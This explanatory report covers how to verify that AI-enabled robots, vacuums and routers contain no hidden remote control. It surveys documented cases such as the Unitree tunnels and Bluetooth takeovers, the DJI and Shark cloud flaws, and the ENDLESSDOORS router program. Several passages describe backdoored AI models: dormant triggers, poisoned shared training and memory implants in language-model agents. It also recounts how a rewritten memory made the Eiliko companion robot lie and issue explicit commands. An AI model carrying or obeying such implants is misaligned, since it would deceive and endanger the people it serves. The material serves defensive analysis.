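# Verifying that AI-enabled devices contain no hidden remote control or backdoors

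## What is a backdoor, and where in a device can one hide?

A backdoor is a hidden way to control a device or an AI model, or to bypass its normal access rules. Home robots, cars, cameras and other devices that run AI have many places where one can hide, because each combines chips, software, online services and a trained model, usually from different companies. Verifying such a device means checking it well enough to say, with some justified confidence, that nobody can secretly control it. Buyers and governments want that assurance because whoever controls a home robot also controls its cameras, microphones and motors.

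It is much easier to show that a device has a backdoor than to show that it has none, because a single discovery is enough. An inspection that finds nothing shows only that certain methods did not detect a backdoor in the parts examined. Much of the work in this field goes into deciding how strong that evidence is.

To illustrate the terms, this section uses an imaginary home robot with wheels, an arm, a camera and a microphone. It connects to its maker's servers over Wi-Fi and to its owner's phone over Bluetooth. A trained model on the robot turns camera images and spoken instructions into movements.

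### The parts of a backdoor

Suppose somebody has added a rule to the robot's login program that skips the password check and gives full control to anyone who sends one particular secret value over the network. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, break any such backdoor into four components. The input source is the network connection. The trigger is the input or condition that activates the backdoor, here the secret value. The payload is what the backdoor does once active, here skipping the password check. The privileged state is what the sender gains, here root access, or full control over the operating system. A backdoor needs all four to work. The input source can also be the robot's clock, in which case the backdoor activates on a chosen date without anyone sending anything.

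A control channel is the route by which commands reach a device from outside, such as a cloud connection, a radio link or a tunnel (a private connection wrapped inside ordinary internet traffic). The robot's phone app needs one, so having a control channel is not suspicious in itself. A backdoor can use the advertised channel or add an unadvertised one. A backdoor triggered by a timer needs no control channel.

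People often use "backdoor" for two other things, hidden functionality and vulnerabilities. Hidden functionality is a working feature, whatever its purpose, that the maker does not document and the user cannot see or refuse, such as a factory test mode left in a finished robot. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the design did not intend.

Specialists disagree on what counts as a backdoor. Wysopal and Eng, in *Static Detection of Application Backdoors*, described backdoors as a way of bypassing authentication or other security controls, with no mention of motive. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposed that a mechanism must meet three criteria to qualify: intent, consent and access. A remote-support tool that the owner had knowingly accepted would presumably not qualify. Concealment is a good basis for the definition because an inspector can establish it more easily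 than intent, by comparing a device with its manual.

Whether a feature is called a backdoor can matter commercially. In March 2025 the security firm Tarlogic announced a "backdoor" in the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip used in many connected devices. It had found 29 undocumented commands, some of which could read and change the chip's memory. Tarlogic later said that "hidden feature" was the better term, but added that the commands could help someone conceal a real backdoor (Security Affairs, 2025). The chip's maker, Espressif (2025), complained that parts of the press had not taken the correction into account. In its *Security Advisory Follow-Up* (2025), the company described the commands as mainly debugging tools and said they add no risk in most products, because the program able to issue them already has full access to the memory. That argument about danger is reasonable, but the commands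 were still working features missing from the documentation.

### How the public catalogue sorts these cases

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of accidental and deliberate flaws that make products insecure. Version 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 with 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Security researchers attach a CWE number when they report a problem in a product, so the number roughly indicates what kind of problem they think they have found.

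MITRE's *CWE-912*, Hidden Functionality, covers functions that are undocumented, outside the specification and not reachable through any interface obvious to users or administrators. It includes malicious code, but also hidden games and the built-in accounts that developers leave behind to make maintenance cheaper. MITRE lists even functions without a malicious purpose because each gives an attacker something more to exploit.

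CWE-506, Embedded Malicious Code, is a special case of it. MITRE applies this entry to code that "appears to be malicious in nature", and the word "appears" reflects that an analyst is judging from the outside. CWE-510, Trapdoor, is one level below CWE-506 and is the entry closest to the everyday idea of a backdoor. It describes a hidden piece of code that lets anyone who supplies a special input bypass the normal security checks.

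CWE-306, Missing Authentication for Critical Function, belongs to a different branch. It covers products that perform an important action without checking who requested it. MITRE's *CWE-306* attributes this to an omission at the design stage. Such omissions are common. The entry cites a 2022 study that reported 56 vulnerabilities in industrial equipment from ten vendors and called the products "insecure by design." Several of the vendors required no authentication for critical functions.

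Recent reports apply three of these numbers, 912, 506 and 306, to real products. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-2894 Detail* lists a remote-access service in the Unitree Go1 robot dog under CWE-912. *ENDLESSDOORS*, from the security firm VulnCheck, classifies a remote-control program in Zbtlink routers as CWE-506. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a flaw in the Unitree G1 EDU humanoid under CWE-306. The Go1 entry uses the words "undocumented backdoor" but carries the neutral number, CWE-912. The hackers' group that chose the number could show that the maker had not documented the service, but no CWE number establishes what the maker wanted it for.

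### Why intent is hard to prove

Thomas and Francillon explain the difficulty by comparing four versions of the same system: the one the developer intended, the one that actually runs, the one the user expects, and the one an analyst reconstructs by taking the product apart. They describe each as a finite-state machine, a map of the conditions a system can be in and what moves it from one to another. A backdoor is present in the developer's version and in the running system but absent from the user's. The analyst can examine the running system but not the version in the developer's head.

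Sometimes the code itself shows that a backdoor is intentional. If it contains a written-out path from trigger to payload, such as a comparison with a built-in password, then someone wrote that comparison, and Thomas and Francillon class it as an intentional backdoor. In other cases the path relies on a programming error, such as a buffer overflow, in which a program copies more data into a space than the space can hold and overwrites whatever is next to it. Programmers often make this mistake by accident, but they can also make it on purpose. Thomas and Francillon call the deliberate version a deniable backdoor and conclude that it is technically indistinguishable from an accidental vulnerability.

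The remaining evidence is circumstantial. Where a project keeps a full history of its source code, investigators can find the change that introduced the flaw and the account that made it, as happened with a failed attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel in 2003. Where only finished software exists, they can compare successive versions and ask whether the change had any legitimate purpose. A fragment of code is also suspicious if it does nothing except raise someone's privileges and normal operation never reaches it. The two researchers admit that all of this evidence relies on human intuition and falls short of proof.

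They also decomposed eleven real backdoors, mostly from routers and cameras, and found a written-out path in every one, so none was deniable by their definition. This doesn't show that deniable backdoors are rare, because analysts who find one will probably report it as a vulnerability, and the maker will fix it without it ever entering a list of backdoors.

An access path written into a device's code shows that somebody meant to write it, but not why. Manufacturers often describe such code as a leftover debugging aid or a convenience for changing settings remotely, and some of them are surely telling the truth. The distinction has limited practical value for the robot's owner, because an intruder gains the same control whether an engineer forgot a password check or a spy removed it. An inspector will usually make more progress by asking what outsiders can make the device do than by asking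 what its makers intended.

### One robot, layer by layer

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, sorted 39 known attacks relevant to humanoid robots and 35 defences into seven layers, from the hardware up to conversation with people. They emphasise that an attack on one layer can affect those above it. For example, someone who rewrites low-level firmware can distort the robot's estimate of its own position, and through that its decisions, without breaking into anything else. These layers are divided by function, but dividing the home robot by who supplies each part better shows who could tamper with it.

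The robot maker buys its chips. The chip's designers, the firms that license ready-made circuit blocks to them, and the factory that makes the silicon could each alter the circuit before the chip reaches the robot maker. Designers also leave undocumented features in chips for honest reasons. MITRE keeps a separate hardware entry under hidden functionality for undocumented features and "chicken bits", switches that let engineers turn off a new part of a chip if it proves faulty.

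Firmware is the software stored in a device that starts it and runs its hardware. The maker writes some of it, component suppliers deliver more in compiled form, and the assembly plant loads it all. Anyone who later has an hour alone with the robot, including a repairer or a previous owner, might replace it. Surve and colleagues report that humanoids mostly use unsigned firmware, which lacks the cryptographic mark that would let a device reject a substitute. They describe an experiment on an industrial robot in which altered firmware survived a restart and showed the operator false information about what the robot was doing. Insiders can also leave openings in firmware. MITRE's entry on hidden functionality includes the example of a start-up program with undocumented access for failure analysis. Only the designer was supposed to be able to unlock that access, but attackers discovered it by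 reading the code out of the device.

The operating system on a robot like this is often Linux, with the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source toolkit that passes messages between the robot's parts. Both include software from many contributors whom the maker has never met. A contributor can insert malicious code while writing a package, and others can insert it when the maker bundles, distributes or installs the software. MITRE lists all four stages and warns that one or two lines can hold a serious attack. The maker may be as unaware of a backdoor as the customer is. Thomas and Francillon mention manufacturers who unknowingly shipped third-party software with backdoor functions in it.

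Bluetooth and Wi-Fi usually run on a chip with its own firmware, which the robot maker may be unable to read. The robot maker adds code for pairing and first-time set-up. Either the chip maker or the robot maker could insert a backdoor during development. Anyone who uses it later must be within radio range, but a direct Bluetooth connection does not pass through the owner's router, so someone monitoring the home network would miss it.

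Unlike the hiding places described so far, the cloud service is outside the robot. The maker's staff, its hosting contractor, an intruder on its servers or a government with legal power over the company could misuse it at any time after the sale. The robot's own software might work exactly as documented, and the wrong person could still send it valid commands through the channel meant for legitimate ones. Taking the robot apart would reveal the channel but not who is using it. Checking whether the robot accepts incoming connections is not enough either, because a device can open the connection itself from inside the house, as the program in the Zbtlink routers does.

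Updates can change most of these layers after an inspection. Whoever holds the maker's signing key can send new software that every robot will accept as genuine. Surve and colleagues cite work on how outside attackers could do the same by tampering with the components that go into a build, injecting code during the build or stealing the key. An inspection result therefore applies to only one version of the software, which an update may replace a week later.

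More parties could plant a backdoor in the AI model than in any other part of the device. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists the original developer, anyone who later retrains, merges or compresses the model, the service that distributes it, and outsiders who plant material in the training data. If robots in many homes help to train a shared model, an ordinary participant could also do it. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single malicious contributor replaced the shared model with a backdoored one that kept its accuracy. An attacker can also tamper with a system after release without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Matsuoka's examples concern software agents built on language models, where someone can place a dormant instruction in the agent's stored memory, or in the plug-ins and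 settings around the model. Laboratory experiments have demonstrated these elements of an attack separately, but up to 5 August 2026 Matsuoka found no public record of the entire sequence, from dormant implant to coordinated destruction.

Matsuoka makes two further points that apply to the robot. First, a model on a machine with no network connection cannot send anything out, whatever its weights contain, so the harm a bad model can do depends on what the surrounding software permits. Second, a product's country of origin is no evidence of a backdoor, because many different people could have inserted one along the way.

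### Why ordinary testing cannot settle the matter

Suppose the secret value in the robot's login program is 128 bits long, a common size for a cryptographic key. There are 2^128 such values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A laboratory that tried a billion of them every second would need about 3.4 × 10^29 seconds, or roughly 10^22 years, to try them all. A trillion such laboratories working in parallel would still need about eleven billion years.

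Reading the code can sometimes reveal a backdoor that tests don't trigger. MITRE recommends running live tests on a product, recording which parts of its code never ran, and inspecting those parts closely, because an untriggered backdoor's payload will often be among them. This method helps little with a neural network, which typically uses the same weights whether or not a trigger is present.

An AI model can also have triggers that aren't strings of bits. Matsuoka describes the system's behaviour with a condition T(x, e, m, h), where x is the current input, e the state of the environment, m the stored memory and h the surrounding software. The system follows a malicious policy when T = 1 and a normal one when T = 0. The condition might depend on a date, a place, the wording of a document or something that builds up over several exchanges, and there are far too many possible combinations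 to list. Because h is part of the condition, a model that passes its tests in a chat window could still behave differently inside a robot.

A laboratory that cannot try everything can try a random sample. If none of n trials fails, the "rule of three" puts the failure rate at no more than about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To derive the rule, let p be the probability of failure in each trial, so that the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients. By the same reasoning, if a home robot completes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without a dangerous movement, we can be 95% confident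 that its failure rate is at most about one in 1,000 tasks of that kind.

The rule requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states. Accidental faults often come close enough to meeting these conditions, but a deliberately chosen trigger does not. If the laboratory sends the robot a billion random 128-bit values and nothing happens, then by the rule a random value has less than about three chances in a billion of opening the backdoor. This is true, since the actual chance is one in 3.4 × 10^38. But an attacker sends the value that works, so the probability of failure is then 1. A backdoor on a timer breaks the rule in another way, because every trial before the set date comes out clean, however many there are.

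The 3/n figure does limit how often a backdoor would go off by accident under the test conditions, which is useful if the trigger is something like a common household object. But attackers have every reason to choose a trigger that almost never comes up by chance. A robot with a well-made backdoor and a robot with none would both pass the 3,000 tasks, so the result hardly helps to tell them apart.

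## What hidden control channels have been found in commercial robots?

Researchers have found hidden control channels in commercial robots mostly by taking the machines apart, reading their software and monitoring what they send over the network. The known cases fall into three groups. Some are undisclosed services, ways into the robot that the maker installed without telling the owner. Others are undisclosed data flows, telemetry the robot sends without the owner's knowledge. The rest are security flaws, accidental vulnerabilities in the robot or the maker's cloud.

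Much of the public record concerns Unitree Robotics, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. The main reason is that its robots are affordable and easy to get, according to Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The long list of findings is therefore weak evidence that Unitree's robots are less secure than expensive ones that few outsiders have examined.

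### The tunnel in the Unitree Go1

The Unitree Go1 is a four-legged robot that students, university laboratories and companies buy for experiments. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found an undocumented remote-access program in its software. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, the program started when the robot detected an internet connection. It then opened a tunnel through CloudSail, a commercial service that companies normally use to manage their own equipment remotely.

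Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), a group authorized to assign CVE numbers (public identifiers for known flaws), formally disclosed the tunnel in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025). AHA! found no mention of the tunnel in the robot's documentation and no way for owners to opt in or out. Anyone with a valid API key, the secret value that gives a customer access to an online service, could take complete control of a connected robot and use it to get into the rest of the owner's network. AHA! rated the severity 6.1 out of 10, a moderate score that reflects the attacker's need for the key.

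CloudSail's data showed that 1,919 devices carrying Unitree's tunnel had connected to the service at some point, but only two were still active when the researchers looked. The researchers got into active robots and reached the control page and live camera without a login. An intruder could have taken over only two robots at that moment, though most of the 1,919 might have been reachable at one time or another. ZME Science reported that some had connected from the networks of MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo.

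Unitree received its first warning on 2 December 2023, in a Twitter message about a suspected backdoor. On 21 March 2025, the researchers published their findings on Twitter, GitHub and LinkedIn. They emailed the company on 22 March, and it revoked the key the next day without announcing it. AHA! released its own disclosure on 27 March.

Revoking the key locked out anyone who had obtained a copy, but it left the tunnel program on the robots. AHA! warned that the robots would be exposed again if Unitree ever issued another key, and advised owners to disable the program themselves, which means logging in to the robot's on-board computer. According to ZME Science, Unitree replied that hackers had "illegally obtained the management key" of a third-party service, that its newer models did not have the problem, and that such tunnels were common in robotics. Such tunnels may be common, but that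 does not explain why Unitree left this one out of the manual.

There is good evidence that Unitree installed the tunnel on purpose, since a coding mistake wouldn't produce a program that starts with the robot and contacts an outside service. There is much less evidence of why it did so. The researchers found the remains of an older tunnel program and an unfinished payment page, which would be consistent with Unitree planning to sell a remote-control product and then abandoning it. They also wondered whether the payment page was a prepared excuse in case somebody noticed the tunnel, and why robots worldwide had enrolled if the service was meant only for China. Makris told the news site Axios that the cause might be "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming." No published evidence shows that Unitree or anyone else used the tunnel to spy on customers.

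### Telemetry from the Unitree G1

In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre reported in *Cybersecurity AI* that Unitree's smaller humanoid, the G1, regularly sent data to servers in China without notifying its owner. The robot encrypts this traffic, so someone monitoring the network could see that it was sending data but couldn't read it. The researchers instead recorded messages inside the robot just before it encrypted them.

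The researchers recorded for ten minutes on 9 September. Every five minutes the robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes with its battery readings, its orientation, the force and temperature at every joint, the state of its software services, and its processor and memory use. It connected to two servers within five seconds of starting up and reconnected within seconds of any interruption. The researchers argue that sending this data without consent or notice breaches European privacy law.

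A maker could want all of this for maintenance. More alarmingly, the summary of Mayoral-Vilches's longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), lists audio and visual data among the information the robot sends to external servers. In the joint paper, he and his colleagues reported that the microphones and camera fed data to other programs inside the robot, which also had software for streaming video to a cloud service. The robot could therefore transmit sound and pictures, but they conceded that their "limited telemetry inspection" had not let them confirm that it did.

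One of the paper's measurements leaves the question open. A 4.6-kilobyte report every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits per second, yet the paper gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the connection that carried the reports, more than 8,000 times as much. The higher figure might be a brief peak, or the connection might have carried something else. A longer recording that accounted for all the traffic could show which. The paper also seems inconsistent about hardcoded secrets. A table comparing the G1 with the industry average lists the robot as having none, although the text describes secret keys built into every unit.

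Programmers deliberately built the data flow and gave the reporting interval its own setting, but nothing in the recording shows a purpose beyond monitoring the machine. The link matters for control as well as privacy, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the robot used the same servers to coordinate software updates. Whoever runs those servers may therefore be able to change what the robot does, even if every report it sends is harmless.

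The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), which owns a G1, responded by interviewing its robotics expert Jorge Pena Queralta. In ZHAW's *How secure are robots?* he said the university's robot was safe to use because it had no internet connection and so could not send data anywhere. This is a good argument only while the robot stays offline, so it doesn't apply to someone who wants to control one from a phone app. Pena Queralta acknowledged that a robot sold for home use would be a different matter.

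His argument about Bluetooth was weaker. Other researchers had just shown that they could take over a G1 through its Bluetooth connection, and he said the flaw did not affect the university because its staff never used Bluetooth. An intruder needs the robot's Bluetooth to be on, but the owner does not have to be using it. Asked what could be done about the radio, he suggested removing the hardware or hacking into the robot to disable the software, which implies that the university had done neither.

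### Two Bluetooth takeovers of Unitree robots

Like many home devices, Unitree's robots use a short-range Bluetooth connection during set-up to receive the Wi-Fi network's name and password from the owner's phone. On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack that used this connection to gain root access. It worked on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), share firmware. The reports did not give the number of robots in use.

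The attack relied on two basic mistakes. Every robot protected its Bluetooth messages with the same built-in keys, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could communicate with all the others. The set-up software also failed to check the Wi-Fi details it received before acting on them. In their public demonstration, the researchers only restarted a robot, but they warned that an infected robot could find and infect others within range. Makris was particularly worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun to test. He said he had tried to warn the force before publishing and received no answer.

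Unitree handled the disclosure badly. The researchers contacted the company in May 2025, made little progress, and heard nothing more after July. The flaws were still in the firmware when they published. On 29 September, Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. In the meantime, BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots* could only advise owners to disable Bluetooth and call the company. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that this was harder than it sounded because owners "need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

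Makris asked whether Unitree was introducing such flaws on purpose or through sloppy development, and said both answers were equally bad. Nothing in the published evidence suggests the flaws were deliberate. A shared key and a missing check are common errors, and a maker that already controls the software updates would gain little from a weakness that works only at Bluetooth range and that anyone can exploit.

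Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, described two more ways to take full control of the Go2, which he and a colleague found in a week using a robot they had bought. In both demonstrations, they used a vulnerability to install a backdoor, a program that stayed on the robot and ran when somebody pressed a chosen combination of buttons on the hand controller. An inspector who finds a backdoor in a used robot therefore cannot assume that the maker put it there.

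On 27 August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published a second Bluetooth takeover, UniBLEed, this time of the G1 EDU, the research and teaching version of the humanoid. It took him about three months, helped by other researchers' earlier work breaking the encryption on Unitree's firmware. The robot sent its secret key, encrypted, to any nearby device. Only Unitree's cloud was supposed to be able to decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could exploit programming errors in the Wi-Fi set-up software to gain root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a separate flaw that gave root access to someone on the robot's local network.

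In passages quoted in Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), Laflamme warned that an intruder could turn off the roughly 90-pound (41-kilogram) robot's collision detection, spy through its camera and microphones, or replace its AI models with backdoored ones. A mistake in the Wi-Fi software can therefore undo any earlier checks on the models. Laflamme also thought the attack could spread from robot to robot, but he tested this with only two robots in one room. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), nobody had confirmed whether the flaws affected Unitree's other robots.

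Unitree responded much better this time. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud within about two months of the report, before Laflamme published, and paid him $5,000. He called the collaboration close to ideal. The check stopped the attack as he had demonstrated it, but The Hacker News noted that someone who already had a robot's key could still use the remaining flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released firmware version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which is supposed to block the whole attack, though Laflamme has not tested it.

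The company has become easier to work with, but its robots still have security flaws. UniBLEed came eleven months after UniPwn and entered through the same Wi-Fi set-up function. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another flaw in the Go2, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and no known attacks.

### Cloud errors that opened whole fleets

A Bluetooth attacker has to be near the robot, but a mistake in the maker's cloud can remotely expose robots in thousands of homes to one person. This happened with the Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI.

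Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token that proved he owned it. According to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch their live cameras, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of the homes they cleaned. Azdoufal reported the problem to the technology site The Verge.

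DJI said it found the vulnerability in an internal review in late January 2026 and fixed it with automatic updates on 8 and 10 February, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. In the company's first public assurance, a spokesperson wrongly told The Verge that the flaw had been fixed the week before, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still reporting to him, including the journalist's own review unit. Owners had no practical way to check DJI's statement because the error was on the company's servers.

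The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* classifies the case as an AI incident, meaning that harm occurred, rather than as a hazard. The entry's text is labeled as AI-generated. Thousands of homes were exposed, but the only documented access was Azdoufal's own, which doesn't prove that anyone spied on them.

A similar error affected far more vacuums from SharkNinja, a Massachusetts company. Each Shark vacuum holds a digital certificate that identifies it to Amazon's cloud, where SharkNinja runs its service. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), a researcher known as tokay0 took one apart and found that its certificate also let him send messages to other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon region. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought, using the certificate from one to take control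 of the other. On models with the necessary hardware, an intruder could also access the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

To estimate the scale, tokay0 watched one region for 24 hours. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that this turned up more than 1.5 million serial numbers, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a test of the command function. Those vacuums were probably open to attack, but tokay0 did not take them over. Edwin Shuttleworth, a tester at the security firm Finite State, called the case a classic confusion of authentication with authorisation. The cloud checked that a message came from a genuine Shark vacuum, but not whether that vacuum was allowed to control another.

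Tokay0 told SharkNinja about the flaw on 1 March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. It was still open when he published his method in July. SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July, about twenty weeks after his report but only days after the publicity. The company made the fix entirely in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install. The fix stopped one vacuum from commanding another, but the vacuums may still accept root-level commands from the cloud, and SharkNinja itself can presumably still send them. Few people would expect that of a vacuum cleaner, and whether it counts as hidden functionality depends on what the company tells its customers.

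In October 2026 Azdoufal showed that a cloud error can also let an outsider change what an AI system says. The system was Eiliko, Energize Lab's talking companion robot. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes an investigation by The Verge in which Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the entire active fleet. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children. He then rewrote the stored memory of a robot that a reporter had bought. Afterwards the robot got the reporter's name wrong, told a false story about both parents dying in a crash, and argued that the Earth is flat.

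Eiliko kept some of its safeguards and still advised against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it issued sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could alter every robot in the fleet at once. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the findings. Azdoufal could change the robot's behaviour through its memory, so a scan of the language model alone could have missed the problem.

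None of these cloud errors looks deliberate, since they gave strangers a power that the makers largely had already and exposed the makers to bad publicity for no obvious gain. There is one report of a maker using such power against a customer. *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me*, on daily.dev, summarises an engineer's account of a manufacturer that remotely disabled his vacuum after he blocked its telemetry, but the report is second-hand and rests on his word alone.

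### The Ghost Robotics Vision 60

The Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published in July 2026 by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes three high-severity flaws that three Spanish researchers found in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. The most serious was a missing login. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could watch its cameras, control its movements, manage its sensors and operate its emergency stop.

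The other two flaws concerned the operator. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes how someone with a modified app could join a live session without the operator noticing, and how an attacker on the local network could cut the operator off and keep them from regaining control. In every case the attacker needs access to the local network, so these flaws are harder to exploit than an error in a worldwide cloud. They could still matter more on a patrol robot, because the person responsible for it might be unable to stop it.

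INCIBE did not say how many robots were affected and reported no available fix. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already described one critical and two high-severity flaws in an earlier version of the product, and two of the same researchers were involved both times. INCIBE lists the missing login under CWE-306, as it does the G1's Bluetooth flaw, and there is no sign that Ghost Robotics intended the missing login as a backdoor.

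Robots from several countries have had weak security for years. IOActive (2026), a security company, recalls that in 2017 its researchers found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in more than a dozen robots, from makers including SoftBank, Universal Robots, UBTECH and Rethink Robotics.

### How typical are these cases?

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of known weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The security firm VicOne helped build it. Researchers from VicOne's laboratory also organise the group's event, the Robotic Hacking Village, according to a notice on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions. VicOne has a commercial interest in showing that robots are insecure, but others can look up the flaws in the database.

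The group's first analysis, which Modern Robotics & A.I. reported, used data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 records that the group assessed across all categories, 897 (79.1%) described weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required someone to touch the hardware. Of the 255 robot-specific records, 167 (65.5%) described weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in or needing any action by the user. The group judged that 81 of the 255 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, but this is not a count of accidents.

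These are percentages of published flaws, not of robots, so they don't show that a given robot has a 65.5% chance of being open to attack. One record might cover hundreds of thousands of vacuums and another a research machine that sold a few dozen units. The collection also depends on which robots researchers could afford and chose to examine. Even so, the high share of attacks that need no login fits the individual cases well. Many of them arose because a system did not check who was giving commands or whether that person was authorized to give them.

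The group could confirm a fix for only 127 of the 255 robot records (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the remaining flaws may have been fixed, since a maker can repair its cloud or revoke a key without telling anyone, as Unitree did with the Go1, and outsiders may be unable to confirm the change. Owners are in much the same position as the database's editors, with no confirmation that a fix exists for about half of the published robot flaws.

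## What has been found in routers, buses and other connected devices?

There have been warnings about secret remote control in routers, patient monitors, buses and solar inverters, and some were correct. These products contain much the same kinds of chips, firmware and network connections as a home robot, and outsiders have been taking them apart for longer.

In most of these cases, everyone soon agreed that the suspicious function existed but disagreed about its purpose. The purpose was easier to judge when people knew whether the manual mentioned the function, whether programmers had disguised it, and whether the code contained a condition with no legitimate use. If others could not examine the same device, they could debate little except the source's credibility.

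### Three hidden programs in Zbtlink routers

Jacob Baines, chief technology officer of the security firm VulnCheck, bought a Zbtlink 5G router on Alibaba and connected it to an isolated research network. He reported in *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up* that the router repeatedly tried to contact a server on the internet and receive commands from it. Zbtlink is a brand of Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics (ZBT), a Chinese manufacturer that also builds routers for other companies to sell under their own names.

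The program responsible appeared in the router's list of running processes, but it was easy to overlook because it had the name of a task that Linux runs inside its kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux shows the names of kernel tasks in square brackets. Two entries with such a name had no brackets and took up memory as ordinary programs do, because they were ordinary programs, running with root access. Baines identified them as a customised version of a small remote-control tool that somebody had uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub in 2015 and never updated. VulnCheck named the program ENDLESSDOORS.

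According to VulnCheck's advisory, the program tried to contact a server about every 35 seconds. Any server that answered could run any command on the router with root access. Because the router started the connection, a firewall that blocked only incoming connections would not have helped. The program didn't verify the server's identity or encrypt the traffic, so anyone who took over the server's address or a point along the network route could control the router. Baines confirmed this in the laboratory by impersonating the server and taking over his own router.

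He then examined the roughly two dozen firmware files on Zbtlink's download page, which covered 20 models. All of them contained the program and a start-up script that launched it. The version numbers in the advisory appear to be dates, running from September 2020 to August 2025. Baines estimated that at least 100,000 affected routers might be in use worldwide, according to CADE's *Researchers report backdoor in Zbtlink routers affecting thousands of devices*, but nobody knows the exact number.

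Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and give it time to prepare a fix before they publish. VulnCheck published on 5 August 2026 without first telling the maker. Baines argued that private notice makes sense only if the maker did not intend the behaviour. Here the maker's own script started the program on multiple models, so a warning would not have helped owners and would have alerted whoever ran the servers. He published detection rules at the same time so that network administrators could look for affected routers.

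That argument assumes an answer to the disputed question of intent. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reported that experts disagreed over whether the program was intentional, a maintenance feature left in by mistake or the result of a supply-chain attack. NIST's *CVE-2026-66747* records the program as embedded malicious code, but this doesn't settle the question of intent. On 5 August, that classification and the severity score of 9.3 out of 10 came from VulnCheck, and NIST had not yet made its own assessment.

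Zbtlink gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors* reports that the company told The Register the feature was for after-sales maintenance and was generally kept only on sample units. That would not explain why every firmware file on the public download page contained it. Vicens reported for Reuters that on 6 August the company's website described the program as a support tool that it used only at a customer's "explicit request and authorization." Zbtlink suspended sales of the affected routers, withdrew the firmware and promised updates. The Canadian government had issued a security advisory the day before.

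The maintenance explanation is plausible, since a technician in another country could well want this sort of access to repair a router. But Baines told Reuters that it doesn't explain why the program used the name of a system task. He also found no way for a customer to request or authorise a session. The disguise is the best evidence that somebody wanted the program to go unnoticed. It doesn't show whether that person wanted to spy on customers or to keep them from removing a support tool, and DW found no public evidence that anyone had used the program against customers.

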